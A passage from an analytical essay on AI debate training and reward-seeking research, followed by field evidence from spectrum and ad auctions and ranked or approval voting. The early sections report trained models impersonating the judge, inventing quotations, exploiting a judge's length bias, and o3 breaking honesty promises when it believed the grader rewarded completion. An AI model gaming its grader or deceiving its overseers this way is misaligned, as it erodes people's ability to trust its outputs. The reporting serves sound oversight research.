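Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key, but the gap was small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate peaked higher than the baseline, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The comparison combines four debate runs and three baseline runs.

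The researchers consider the behaviour after the peak more important. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that goes wrong later in training is hard to use safely. Slower learning may explain part of debate's advantage. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. A baseline run at the same slower pace would help show how much of the improvement came from Bob.

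The tricks Alice learned in the baseline do suggest that Bob made a difference. She began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic in the game, Alice did not use these tricks late in training, although she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

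Kenton and colleagues also checked whether the debaters were cycling, with each adapting to the other's latest strategy but neither improving overall. They had each version of Alice argue against earlier and later versions of Bob, and saw no clear cycling. Both players improved at first, then roughly stopped improving at about the point where accuracy levelled off.

A further experiment used only a fifth of the training problems. Models trained with an answer key did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised, but rewards from the judge carried over better to new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to exploit a judge's weakness on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. A model could therefore learn to exploit a judge from a few problems and then do so on all the others.

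### What the debaters learned to do

In the main experiment, the prompt told Bob to be an "honest broker" and confirm any correct solution. But his reward rose whenever Alice lost, even if she was right. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. He learned the same adversarial habits as a Bob whose prompt told him to attack. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped. Others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

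Training also overrode instructions to Alice. The researchers told her to give wrong answers, and at first she did, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, she solved problems about as well as she did without the instruction. This is some evidence that reward can outweigh a competing goal, but a goal that comes from a prompt is easy to remove. The researchers call the test mild and leave learned goals to later work.

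In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. If Alice loses whatever she writes, she learns nothing about which solutions are correct. The researchers therefore penalised critiques over a word limit, which they varied from 50 to 150. All these limits worked, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless a developer restricts them.

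No debate theorem implies that Bob's critiques should have a word limit, or what the limit should be. Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle flaw. If so, the judge will miss flaws that a longer critique would have revealed, and Alice will have no reason to avoid them.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Debate still helped. Rebuttals had made no difference with the normal judge, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiment with untrained debaters, but with the weakened judge a rebuttal from Alice raised accuracy further, close to the level the normal judge had reached without one. The arguments got worse, however. Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice replied in capital letters.

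Bob misled the judge when he was rewarded for doing so. Kenton and colleagues also tried two other rewards, using a fixed set of solutions and the true answers. When they rewarded Bob for classifying solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. A critic that knows the truth and is rewarded for conveying it can still struggle to persuade the judge, which weakens the case for assuming that a lie is harder to tell than to refute, at least with this judge.

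### Why another critic exploited the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. In that experiment, the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emphatic language. In longer debates, it first approved a solution, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

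The proposer's accuracy still rose. This can happen as long as the judge approves correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. If a judge approves 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, its verdicts are often wrong, but a correct solution is still three times as likely to be rewarded. An unfairly harsh judge may therefore do less harm in training than a gullible one. But people would be unwise to rely on the harsh judge after training, when they need to know whether a particular answer is right.

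Kenton and colleagues think the difficulty of the problems explains much of the difference. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and judging was also easy for it, which is probably why they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, so both players had more to learn about the mathematics.

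The word limit may matter at least as much. Kenton and colleagues' critic also dominated the game when it had no word limit, even though the problems were harder. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, since Bob also spoke last in their main experiment. Running the harder problems under Wells and colleagues' rules, or the easier ones with a strict word limit, would help separate these explanations.

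The two projects also provide evidence on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debates with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and they conclude that training both players together is essential. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating several arguments and keeping the best, and found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimizing it added little. This matters because the proofs rely on an opponent who finds good replies to whatever strategy Alice adopts. If a fixed critic works just as well, debate's practical benefit comes mostly from showing the judge some criticism.

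### A weak test of prover-estimator debate

Kenton and colleagues trained free-form debaters in front of a judge who makes mistakes, and no theorem covers that combination. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with prover-estimator debate, which a theorem does cover. The estimator gives each sub-claim a probability, and the prover picks one whose probability it disputes.

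The experiments used multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator were separate copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and later experiments used versions with 3 and 8 billion. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged whether sub-claims were true. Each iteration trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score. The prover, as the leader in a Stackelberg game, changed only once every five iterations so that the estimator could keep up.

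Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero, and its KL divergence, which measures how far a model's behaviour has moved from its starting point, stayed almost flat. In a sample debate after training the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave all of them a probability near 50%.

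Guan and Hou's results don't support their strong conclusion that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, rather than from scale or how they implemented the protocol. To show this, they would need a prover that responded to its rewards and learned the wrong behaviour. Their abstract describes agents that converge on strategies for exploiting the estimator, but the flat KL divergence means the prover hardly changed. They say themselves that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

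The training schedule gives a simpler explanation. Training ran for up to 100 iterations and updated the prover in every fifth, so the smallest prover changed about 20 times, under a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Guan and Hou also list limits that make it hard to rule out scale as an explanation. They had little computing power, and the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to run 120 iterations. They kept the debates shallow, although hidden flaws are most dangerous in long chains of claims. They did not measure obfuscation, the problem this protocol was meant to solve.

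The game used in training also differs from the one in the theorem. In the theorem, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In training, the estimator instead learned from the true value of each sub-claim, as determined by a judge far more capable than either debater. A supervisor of a strong AI would have neither those values nor such a judge.

The experiment shows that small models can't reliably split a claim into relevant parts, a skill the theorem assumes. Guan and Hou propose a sensible order for further tests. A researcher would first make sure the judge's labels are consistent, then check that the prover's sub-claims make sense, then train the estimator on its own until its probabilities are accurate. They would then train the prover and estimator together, and test hidden flaws last.

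The most successful training run so far used a protocol without a theorem, and the protocol with a theorem has had only a weak test, so the results can't show whether a proof makes training more likely to succeed. A better comparison would use the same capable model and the same judge for free-form debate, prover-estimator debate and the newer protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy. It would also include problems with flaws that the opponent can't easily find.

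### Whether training makes models want the reward

Proofs about incentives describe participants who want to maximize their payoff. These proofs can be useful even if a model trained by debate has no such goal, because they can also show which behaviour earns reward and so becomes more common in training. They don't show how the model will act in situations that training did not cover. A model that learned to solve problems honestly and one that learned to work out what the judge rewards may behave identically as long as the judge rewards honesty.

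Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To change that belief, they made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of artificial documents. One set said that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test.

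They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could complete its work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
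| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was mostly honest when it thought the grader wanted honesty, and mostly dishonest when it thought the grader wanted the task done. In 14 coding tests, the models also became more willing during training to follow the grader's preferences on programming style over those of users or developers. Their responses to disagreements that didn't involve a grader changed comparatively little, so the documents didn't simply have more influence on later versions in general.

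Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers tested a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that someone else had trained to hack its rewards. Its behaviour shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. Training with an exploitable judge may therefore do lasting damage by making a model's behaviour depend more on what the grader prefers.

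Reward-seeking partly helps an oversight scheme that has an incentive proof. A model that pursues the grader's approval resembles the participant in the proof, so it should respond to the incentive if the scheme really does reward honesty more than dishonesty. But its response depends on what it believes about the grader. If it wrongly believes that the judge prefers confident answers, a proof that honesty earns more reward will not make it honest until experience corrects that belief. It also has a reason to look for the judge's mistakes, and the proofs are weakest where the judge makes mistakes.

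A model's incentive to please a grader disappears when nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The second kind has no reason to keep pleasing a grader who can no longer affect what it cares about. Their test can't tell the two apart, because both try to please the grader while oversight lasts.

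It is also uncertain how widely the finding applies. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The two results are compatible if reward-seeking depends on how a developer trains a model, but so far they cover only a few model families.

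One hypothesis is that more varied training tasks encourage reward-seeking. The habit of working out what the grader wants can earn reward on every kind of task, while a trick that works only in programming earns reward only on programming tasks. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even when it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common. If the hypothesis is right, a developer who uses debate to train a model on many subjects should expect more reward-seeking than Kenton and colleagues would have seen with mathematics alone.

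## What happened when auction theory was put to use

Participants in laboratory auctions usually play for tens of dollars, but governments and advertising companies have used similar rules for decades with billions at stake, and many of their bidders hire auction theorists. New Zealand's government chose an auction format backed by a proof that bidders do best by bidding truthfully, and was embarrassed by the result. An American format without such a proof has spread around the world.

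### New Zealand's second-price sales

In 1990, New Zealand began auctioning rights to use radio spectrum. On the advice of a consulting firm, NERA, the government used second-price sealed bids for its first four sales. *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (Milgrom 2004) reports that one firm bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000, and another bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. Consultants had projected total revenue of NZ$250 million, but the government received NZ$36 million.

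The first firm would probably have bid much less than NZ$7 million in a first-price auction, so a large gap between bid and price does not show that the theorem failed. Vickrey proved that the two formats raise the same revenue on average if bidders are risk-neutral and draw their values independently from the same distribution, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020). New Zealand changed to first-price auctions anyway. Milgrom notes that this hid the winners' profits from the public but did not guarantee higher prices.

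Some lots attracted little serious competition. The New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering* (1990) lists 16 bids for one lot. The highest was NZ$307,700, the next two were NZ$45,000 and NZ$11,000, and the lowest was zero. Under a second-price rule, the winner would pay NZ$45,000, or only NZ$11,000 if the runner-up had not bid. Bidders have a reason to be truthful under the theorem, but that doesn't ensure competition. A sensible minimum price would at least have prevented the NZ$6 sale.

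The government also applied the theorem to a problem it doesn't cover. It sold seven nearly identical television licences at the same time, each in its own second-price auction:

| Winner | Licences won | Winning bids (NZ$) | Price of each (NZ$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sky Network TV | 4 | 1,121,000 to 2,371,000 | 401,000 |
| United Christian Broadcast | 1 | 685,200 | 401,000 |
| BCL | 1 | 255,124 | 200,000 |
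| Totalisator Agency Board | 1 | 401,000 | 100,000 |

The Totalisator Agency Board bid NZ$401,000 for each of six licences and won only one, for which it paid a quarter of its bid. BCL bid much less for a single licence and paid twice what the Board paid.

Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in each of these auctions for a firm that cares only about that licence. But a broadcaster that needs just one licence, and would accept any of the seven, has to guess how many to bid for. If it bids for all seven, it may have to buy several, and if it bids for one, it may lose while a rival willing to pay less wins another at a low price. The government could have protected such bidders by giving the licences to the seven highest bidders and charging each the eighth-highest bid.

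The low revenue is weaker evidence against the design than it looks, because the consultants' projection may have been too high. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that prices in New Zealand's mobile-phone auctions were very similar to American prices after adjusting for demographic differences.

### An American format without a guarantee

The United States used to award spectrum licences by comparing applicants' plans, and later by lottery. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions Spectrum Series* (2024), the least valuable mobile-phone licences alone drew about 400,000 lottery applications. In 1993, Congress authorised auctions, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a design based on proposals by Milgrom and Robert Wilson and by Preston McAfee.

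In this simultaneous ascending auction, firms bid on many licences over a series of rounds. After each round, the FCC announces the highest bid on every licence and a new minimum, perhaps 5% or 10% higher. Bidding stays open on all the licences until nobody wants to raise a bid on any of them. An activity rule stops firms from waiting to see what others do. For instance, a firm that has been bidding for ten licences cannot start bidding for eleven late in the auction.

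A firm that loses one licence can switch to a similar one that has become cheaper, so it avoids the guesswork of the New Zealand sale. Milgrom reports that close substitutes sold for similar prices, unlike in most older designs. The 1994 auctions raised about $20 billion, twice the forecast, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the format with raising hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide.

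Honest bidding is not a dominant strategy in this auction. Suppose two identical licences are for sale. Firm A values each at $10 million, and firm B wants only one, which it values at $8 million. If A bids for both until B gives up, it pays $8 million for each and earns $4 million. If A settles for one licence at the start, the price stays near zero and A earns almost $10 million. Economists call this demand reduction. It lowers the seller's revenue, and here it also means B wins a licence that A values more.

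Firms can also use bids to send messages. Klemperer (2002) describes U.S. West and McLeod competing for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. U.S. West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that McLeod had seemed sure to win, using the last three digits to refer to the Rochester lot. McLeod understood the threat and dropped out of Rochester. It then outbid U.S. West in Iowa, so the threat cost U.S. West nothing.

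A further weakness is that a firm needing two neighbouring licences may win one and find the other too expensive. The FCC reduced this risk by making its early licences cover large areas. It made that decision, and limited how much spectrum one company could hold, before bidding began. The auction probably owed much of its success to such choices and to letting bidders see prices and change their minds.

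### Klemperer's argument from the European sales

In 2000 and 2001, nine European countries auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones. Paul Klemperer, the principal auction theorist advising the British government, compares the results in *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (2001). Most analysts thought the licences were worth roughly the same per head across Western Europe, but the revenues varied enormously:

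| Country | Date | For sale | Bidders | Euros per head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | March–April 2000 | 5 licences | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 5 licences | 6 | 170 |
| Germany | July–August 2000 | 12 blocks | 7 | 615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 5 licences | 6 | 240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 12 blocks | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland | November–December 2000 | 4 licences | 4 | 20 |
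| Belgium | March 2001 | 4 licences | 3 | 45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 4 licences | 3 | 45 |
| Denmark | September 2001 | 4 licences | 5 | 95 |

The Netherlands, Italy and Switzerland closely copied the British ascending auction. Under the British rules, each firm could win at most one licence, so no firm could hold down prices by bidding for fewer licences (demand reduction). Since the rules gave bidders similar incentives in all four countries, those incentives can't explain why Britain raised more than thirty times as much per head as Switzerland.

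Klemperer's explanation is that the copies attracted too few bidders. Existing phone companies valued a licence most because they already had customers and networks. They could outbid any newcomer in an ascending auction, so newcomers who expected to lose would not enter. Britain had four existing companies and five licences, so at least one newcomer had to win, and nine newcomers entered. The Netherlands had five existing companies and five licences, and the strongest potential rivals formed partnerships with those companies instead of bidding against them.

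Only one newcomer, Versatel, took part in the Dutch sale. It stopped bidding after Telfort, one of the existing companies, threatened to sue it for damages if it continued. Eric van Damme, an economist at Tilburg University, notes that the auction lasted 306 rounds, so a long auction is not necessarily competitive.

In Switzerland, the number of bidders fell from nine to four in the final week, partly because the government allowed firms to join forces. With four licences for four bidders, the price hardly rose above a very low minimum. The government tried to change the rules, but the remaining bidders successfully argued that it was legally bound by the original ones. Britain had kept the right to cancel its sale in such circumstances.

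Falling confidence in 3G explains part of the pattern, and probably most of the drop in 2001. It doesn't explain the Swiss result, because analysts still expected 400 to 600 euros per head the week before that auction was due to start. Klemperer had published his argument before the Dutch sale, in an early version of *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002), and the Dutch press quoted it. A forecast is better evidence than an explanation made afterwards, especially when it comes from someone who worked on the most successful design.

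Germany's auction fits the argument less well. It attracted only seven bidders, and some firms appeared to be signalling to each other, yet it raised almost as much per head as Britain's. Klemperer thinks Deutsche Telekom made a mistake by pushing up the price to drive out a rival, then giving up just when a rival might have quit. Austria copied the German design three months later. Its largest phone company told the press that it would be satisfied with two of the twelve blocks if the other five firms behaved similarly, and bidding ended soon after it began.

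Klemperer concludes that attracting entry and preventing collusion matter most. He considers advanced auction theory of second-order importance at best, and writes that good auction design is "really good undergraduate industrial organisation". Denmark, which had four existing companies and four licences, took his advice and used sealed bids to give newcomers a chance. One newcomer won a licence, and revenue was almost double what most people had expected.

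The European evidence supports him on revenue, but he acknowledges that it can't show whether most of these governments achieved their main aim, which was to get the licences to the firms that valued them most.

### Buying back television channels

In 2016 and 2017, the FCC used an auction with a much stronger guarantee to move spectrum from television to mobile phones. It first offered each television station a high price to give up its licence, then gradually lowered the offers. A station could leave at any time and keep broadcasting. Once departures left no channel for a remaining station, the FCC bought that station's licence at its current offer. The FCC then sold the cleared spectrum to phone companies.

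Checking whether the remaining stations could share the available channels was a very hard computing problem. Li notes that it involved up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million possible conflicts, and that most bidders could not have checked the calculations. But the owner of an independent station needed only to compare the current offer with the value of staying on the air, because honest bidding was obviously dominant. Milgrom and Segal prove this for a class of such auctions in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*. The proof assumes "single-minded" bidders, which here means that each owns only one station.

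The FCC began with an ambitious target and reduced it until the phone companies were willing to pay enough:

| Spectrum to clear | Stations asked for | Phone companies offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

The final stage left more than $7 billion for the US Treasury. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, call the auction a triumph but also show how a company with several stations could profit from keeping one out of the sale.

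In one example, only one of three stations can stay on the air, and offers start at 900. One company owns two of the stations, worth 100 and 300 as businesses, and another company owns the third, worth 500.

| | Honest bidding | First company withholds its 300 station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Station that stays on the air | The one worth 500 | The one worth 300 |
| Price of each station sold | 500 | 900 |
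| First company's profit | 600 | 800 |
| Total cost to the government | 1,000 | 1,800 |

If everyone bids honestly, the station worth 500 leaves the auction when the price falls to 500, and the first company sells both of its stations at that price. If the company instead withholds one station from the start, that station fills the only channel while the price is still 900, and the company sells its other station for 900. It gives up a profit of 200 on the withheld station but earns 400 more on the one it sells. The station that stays on the air is then worth 300 instead of 500, so 200 of value is lost.

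According to Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, 482 owners held the 1,670 stations in the main sample, and 302 of those owners had just one. More than 80% of the stations therefore belonged to an owner with at least one other, but withholding a station is profitable only when the owner's stations compete for channels.

Doraszelski and colleagues estimated what each station was worth and simulated the auction. In their simulations, strategic withholding raised payments to stations by 13.5% with the final target of 84 MHz, and by 42.4% with the original target. These figures come from comparing two simulations, so they don't show how much withholding actually occurred. The researchers consider them conservative, partly because they assumed that every eligible station took part, although fewer than half did.

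They also point to three private equity firms that bought 48 stations before the auction. The firms sold 19 to the FCC, mostly at large profits, and soon sold another 26 elsewhere at a loss. This fits a plan to withhold some stations, but the firms may also have hoped to sell the FCC more stations until it reduced its target.

The guarantee covered too few of the stations, and the designers could have learned this from ownership records before the auction began. Doraszelski and colleagues suggest forbidding owners to withhold only their less important stations. In their simulations, this rule removed 71% to 89% of the extra cost. A designer who finds that an assumption fails may therefore be able to keep the format and add a rule.

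### Advertising auctions

When Google introduced its auction for search advertisements in 2002, it placed the highest bidder at the top of the page, the second-highest next, and so on. For each click, an advertiser paid the bid of the advertiser below it. Google mistakenly claimed that this auction had the same property as Vickrey's.

Suppose the top position gets 100 clicks and the next gets 80. An advertiser earns $10 from each click, and its rivals bid $9 and $2.

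| Bid | Position | Profit under Google's rule | Profit under VCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 (truthful) | Top | $100 | $660 |
| $8 | Second | $640 | $640 |

Under Google's rule, the advertiser does better by bidding $8, because it gives up only 20 clicks and pays $2 per click instead of $9. Under VCG, it pays for the clicks its rivals lose because it takes part, so bidding truthfully is best. An advertiser who believed Google's claim could have lost a lot of money.

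Google's auction still grew rapidly. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, show that it has equilibria in which advertisers with higher values get better positions, and that the one with the lowest revenue raises the same amount as VCG with truthful bids. Google, where both worked, considered switching to VCG in the summer of 2002 but decided against it because its engineers were busy, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids. Until they did, charging VCG prices on the old, lower bids would have reduced revenue.

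In 2012, Google introduced a version of VCG for advertisements that match the content of a web page. VCG made it easier to vary the size and number of these advertisements, because a truthful bid does not depend on how the page is arranged. Varian and Harris thought Google's version was working well, but they gave no figures. Facebook also used VCG. Several objections to VCG matter less in advertising than in a spectrum sale, because one advertiser may bid in many small auctions and has time to learn.

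Exchanges for display advertisements, such as banners, usually ran second-price auctions when Varian and Harris were writing. By the end of 2019, most large exchanges, including Google's, had moved to first-price auctions, partly because websites had begun to compare offers from several exchanges. Suppose one exchange receives bids of $10 and $4, and another receives $6 and $5. If each passes on its second-highest bid, the website chooses the $5 offer over the $4 one, and the advertiser who bid $10 loses. As in New Zealand, the combined system was not strategy-proof, even though each auction was strategy-proof on its own.

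### Can bidders trust the auctioneer?

Advertisers also had reason to wonder whether exchanges followed their own rules. In a sealed second-price auction, a dishonest auctioneer can add a fake bid just below the winner's. Economists call an auction credible if the auctioneer has no incentive to break the rules in ways that bidders can't detect.

A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid, and false claims about other bids can't change the price. An ascending auction can also be credible, although the seller can pretend that someone else is still bidding. Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. The price has reached 80 and only one real bidder is left. The seller can accept 80 now, or use a fake bidder to push the price to 90. The real bidder has only a 50% chance of staying in that long,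 so faking bids would bring in 45 on average.

In this example, the seller can gain by bluffing only while the price is below 50. A seller who sets a minimum price of 50 at the start therefore has no reason to bluff later. In a sealed auction, the seller already knows the highest bid, so bluffing carries no such risk.

The general theorem covers auctions that maximize the seller's revenue and charge only winners, when bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Among these, the first-price auction is the only credible one with a single round of sealed bids, and the ascending auction is the only credible one that is strategy-proof. A seller who wants sealed bids must therefore choose between credibility and strategy-proofness.

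Publishing the bids can make cheating harder. New Zealand's government published every bidder's name and bid in the 16-bid auction, so an invented bidder would have needed a plausible identity. But publication can hurt the winner in later negotiations, as in Rothkopf's example of the builder.

An AI developer may have a similar credibility problem if it promises to penalize a system less for admitting a mistake than for hiding one. The system usually can't see how the developer decides its reward. It may learn what the developer actually rewards through repeated training, but a promise about what will happen after deployment is harder to test.

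### What field evidence can establish

Researchers rarely know bidders' true values outside the laboratory, so they can't tell from a bid of NZ$401,000 whether the bidder was honest, or from a high price whether the right firm won. Doraszelski and colleagues had to estimate stations' values from business data, so their results depend on those estimates as well as on their model of bidding.

Governments also choose designs to suit their circumstances. Denmark's sealed-bid auction raised 95 euros per head, while the other eight European sales averaged 236. The gap doesn't show that sealed bids work badly, because Denmark chose them when it expected little competition, and it sold its licences after the market had collapsed. Its revenue was high compared with forecasts made at the time, which is a fairer test, though forecasts can also be wrong.

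Field data can still test a theory if it predicts a pattern that researchers can observe. In oil and gas auctions, a company that already drills next to a site knows more about it than other bidders do. Theory predicts that the others will bid less often, break even on average, and lose money on the sites where the neighbour chose not to bid. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that the data support these predictions. In another study, a researcher used records of later oil production to estimate what winning bidders had earned.

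Some of the most useful field evidence doesn't require knowing bidders' values. Ownership records, the number of serious bidders and threatening letters can show that an assumption has failed, even when nobody can calculate how much harm the failure did.

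## What happened when voting rules were reformed

In one respect, elections provide better evidence than auctions, where bidders' true values are usually hidden. A ranked ballot lists a voter's preferences, and most American cities and states that use ranked-choice voting publish every ballot. Anyone can use these ballots to work out who would have won each head-to-head contest, if voters ranked honestly. Approval ballots reveal less, because a voter who marks one candidate may like only that one or may be leaving out a second choice to help the first.

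### Single marks in Fargo and St. Louis

In 2018, Fargo, North Dakota, became the first American city to adopt approval voting, with 64% of voters in favour. St. Louis, Missouri, followed in 2020 with 68%. Fargo elected its mayor and city commission this way, while St. Louis uses approval voting to choose two finalists for a second election.

In theory, marking one's favourite is always safe, but marking a second choice may help or hurt. Before the St. Louis referendum, the political scientist Jack Nagel warned that if everyone marked only one candidate, the system would collapse into conventional voting, as Penn Today reported in *Proposition D seeks to remake St. Louis elections* (2020). Smith (2022), in *Approval voting in Fargo North Dakota, St.Louis Missouri, and versus IRV*, and Ballotpedia's *Approval voting* give figures for four races:

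| Race | Candidates marked per voter | Share who marked the leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 (7 candidates) | 1.59 | 65% |
| Fargo commission, 2022 (15 candidates for two seats) | 3.07 | 42.5% |
| St. Louis mayoral primary, 2021 (4 candidates) | 1.56 | 57% |
| St. Louis mayoral primary, 2025 | 1.40 | 68% |

An average of 1.56 candidates per voter means that at least 44% of voters marked only one, and an average of 1.40 means that at least 60% did. The commission race had more candidates and two winners, so voters had more reason to mark several. Across the 38 races in the approval.vote database, the average is 1.3.

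The extra marks could still have decided who advanced from the 2021 primary, though the totals can't show whether they did. Voters made 25,090 more marks than they would have with one vote each, and Cara Spencer, the second finalist, finished only 3,473 marks ahead of Lewis Reed in third place.

A poll in Fargo gives some idea of why people marked only one candidate. FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting vs. Approval Voting* reports that 60% of respondents had voted for only one candidate for mayor and 30% said they had voted strategically. FairVote campaigns for ranked-choice voting, and its account of the poll is inconsistent. Elsewhere on the same page, it describes the strategic voters as nearly a third of those who marked one candidate, which would be only about 18% of respondents. Even if the 30% figure is correct, strategy explains at most half of the ballots marking one candidate. Some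 of the rest may reflect confusion, since only 51% of respondents could correctly say what approval voting is.

FairVote argues that voters mark only one candidate because marking a second choice can defeat their first, and points out that candidates encouraged this. Fargo's mayor, Tim Mahoney, expected every candidate to tell supporters to "just vote once". Smith, writing for RangeVoting.org, which promotes approval voting and a version with scores, replies that marking one candidate is often sensible. A voter whose favourite is one of the two front-runners usually gains nothing by marking the other. But supporters of Hukun Dabar, who finished fourth, would have had no say in which front-runner won if they marked only him.

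Smith also thinks voters quickly learned to use the rule well. Suppose there are three serious candidates, and each voter marks those she likes better than her average for the three. If her preferences are random, she is equally likely to mark one or two, for an average of 1.5. The average numbers of marks per voter for mayor in 2021 and 2022 were close to this. The match is weak evidence, because the same model predicts an average of two marks if there are four serious candidates, and Smith decided who was serious after seeing the results. A mixture of shrewd and confused voters could also average 1.5.

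A 2020 poll more directly supports one part of the theory. According to *Approval Voting in North Dakota*, a March 2025 handout that favours the method, 69% of Fargo voters felt they could vote for their favourite without worrying about "electability". The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting and helped conduct the poll, also describes it in *Fargo's first approval voting election results and voter experience*.

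FairVote's other objection is that in three St. Louis council races in 2021, the candidate who led the approval round lost the second election. In Ward 17, 69% of voters in the approval round had marked the loser and 46% had marked the winner. But citywide turnout was 30% higher in the second election, so a different group of voters may have produced these reversals.

### Burlington and Alaska

In the 18-voter example of ranked-choice voting, the count eliminated Centre, who would have beaten either rival head to head. Theorists call such a candidate a Condorcet winner. Much the same thing happened in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, give the ballots for the last three candidates, who were Bob Kiss, a Progressive, Andy Montroll, a Democrat, and Kurt Wright, a Republican:

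| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second choice | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |

Montroll had the fewest first choices and was eliminated. Kiss gained 1,332 of his ballots and Wright 767, and Kiss won by 4,314 to 4,064. But 1,513 of Wright's supporters preferred Montroll to Kiss. Together with Montroll's own 2,554 supporters, that made 4,067 voters who preferred Montroll to Kiss, against 3,477 who preferred Kiss. Montroll would also have beaten Wright, by 4,597 to 3,668.

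Those 1,513 voters helped elect their last choice by ranking their favourite first. If 372 of them had put Montroll first instead, Wright would have come last and Montroll would have won.

Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House followed the same pattern. Two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, ran against a Democrat, Mary Peltola. The counts come from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022).

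| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

The count eliminated Begich, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Head to head, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.

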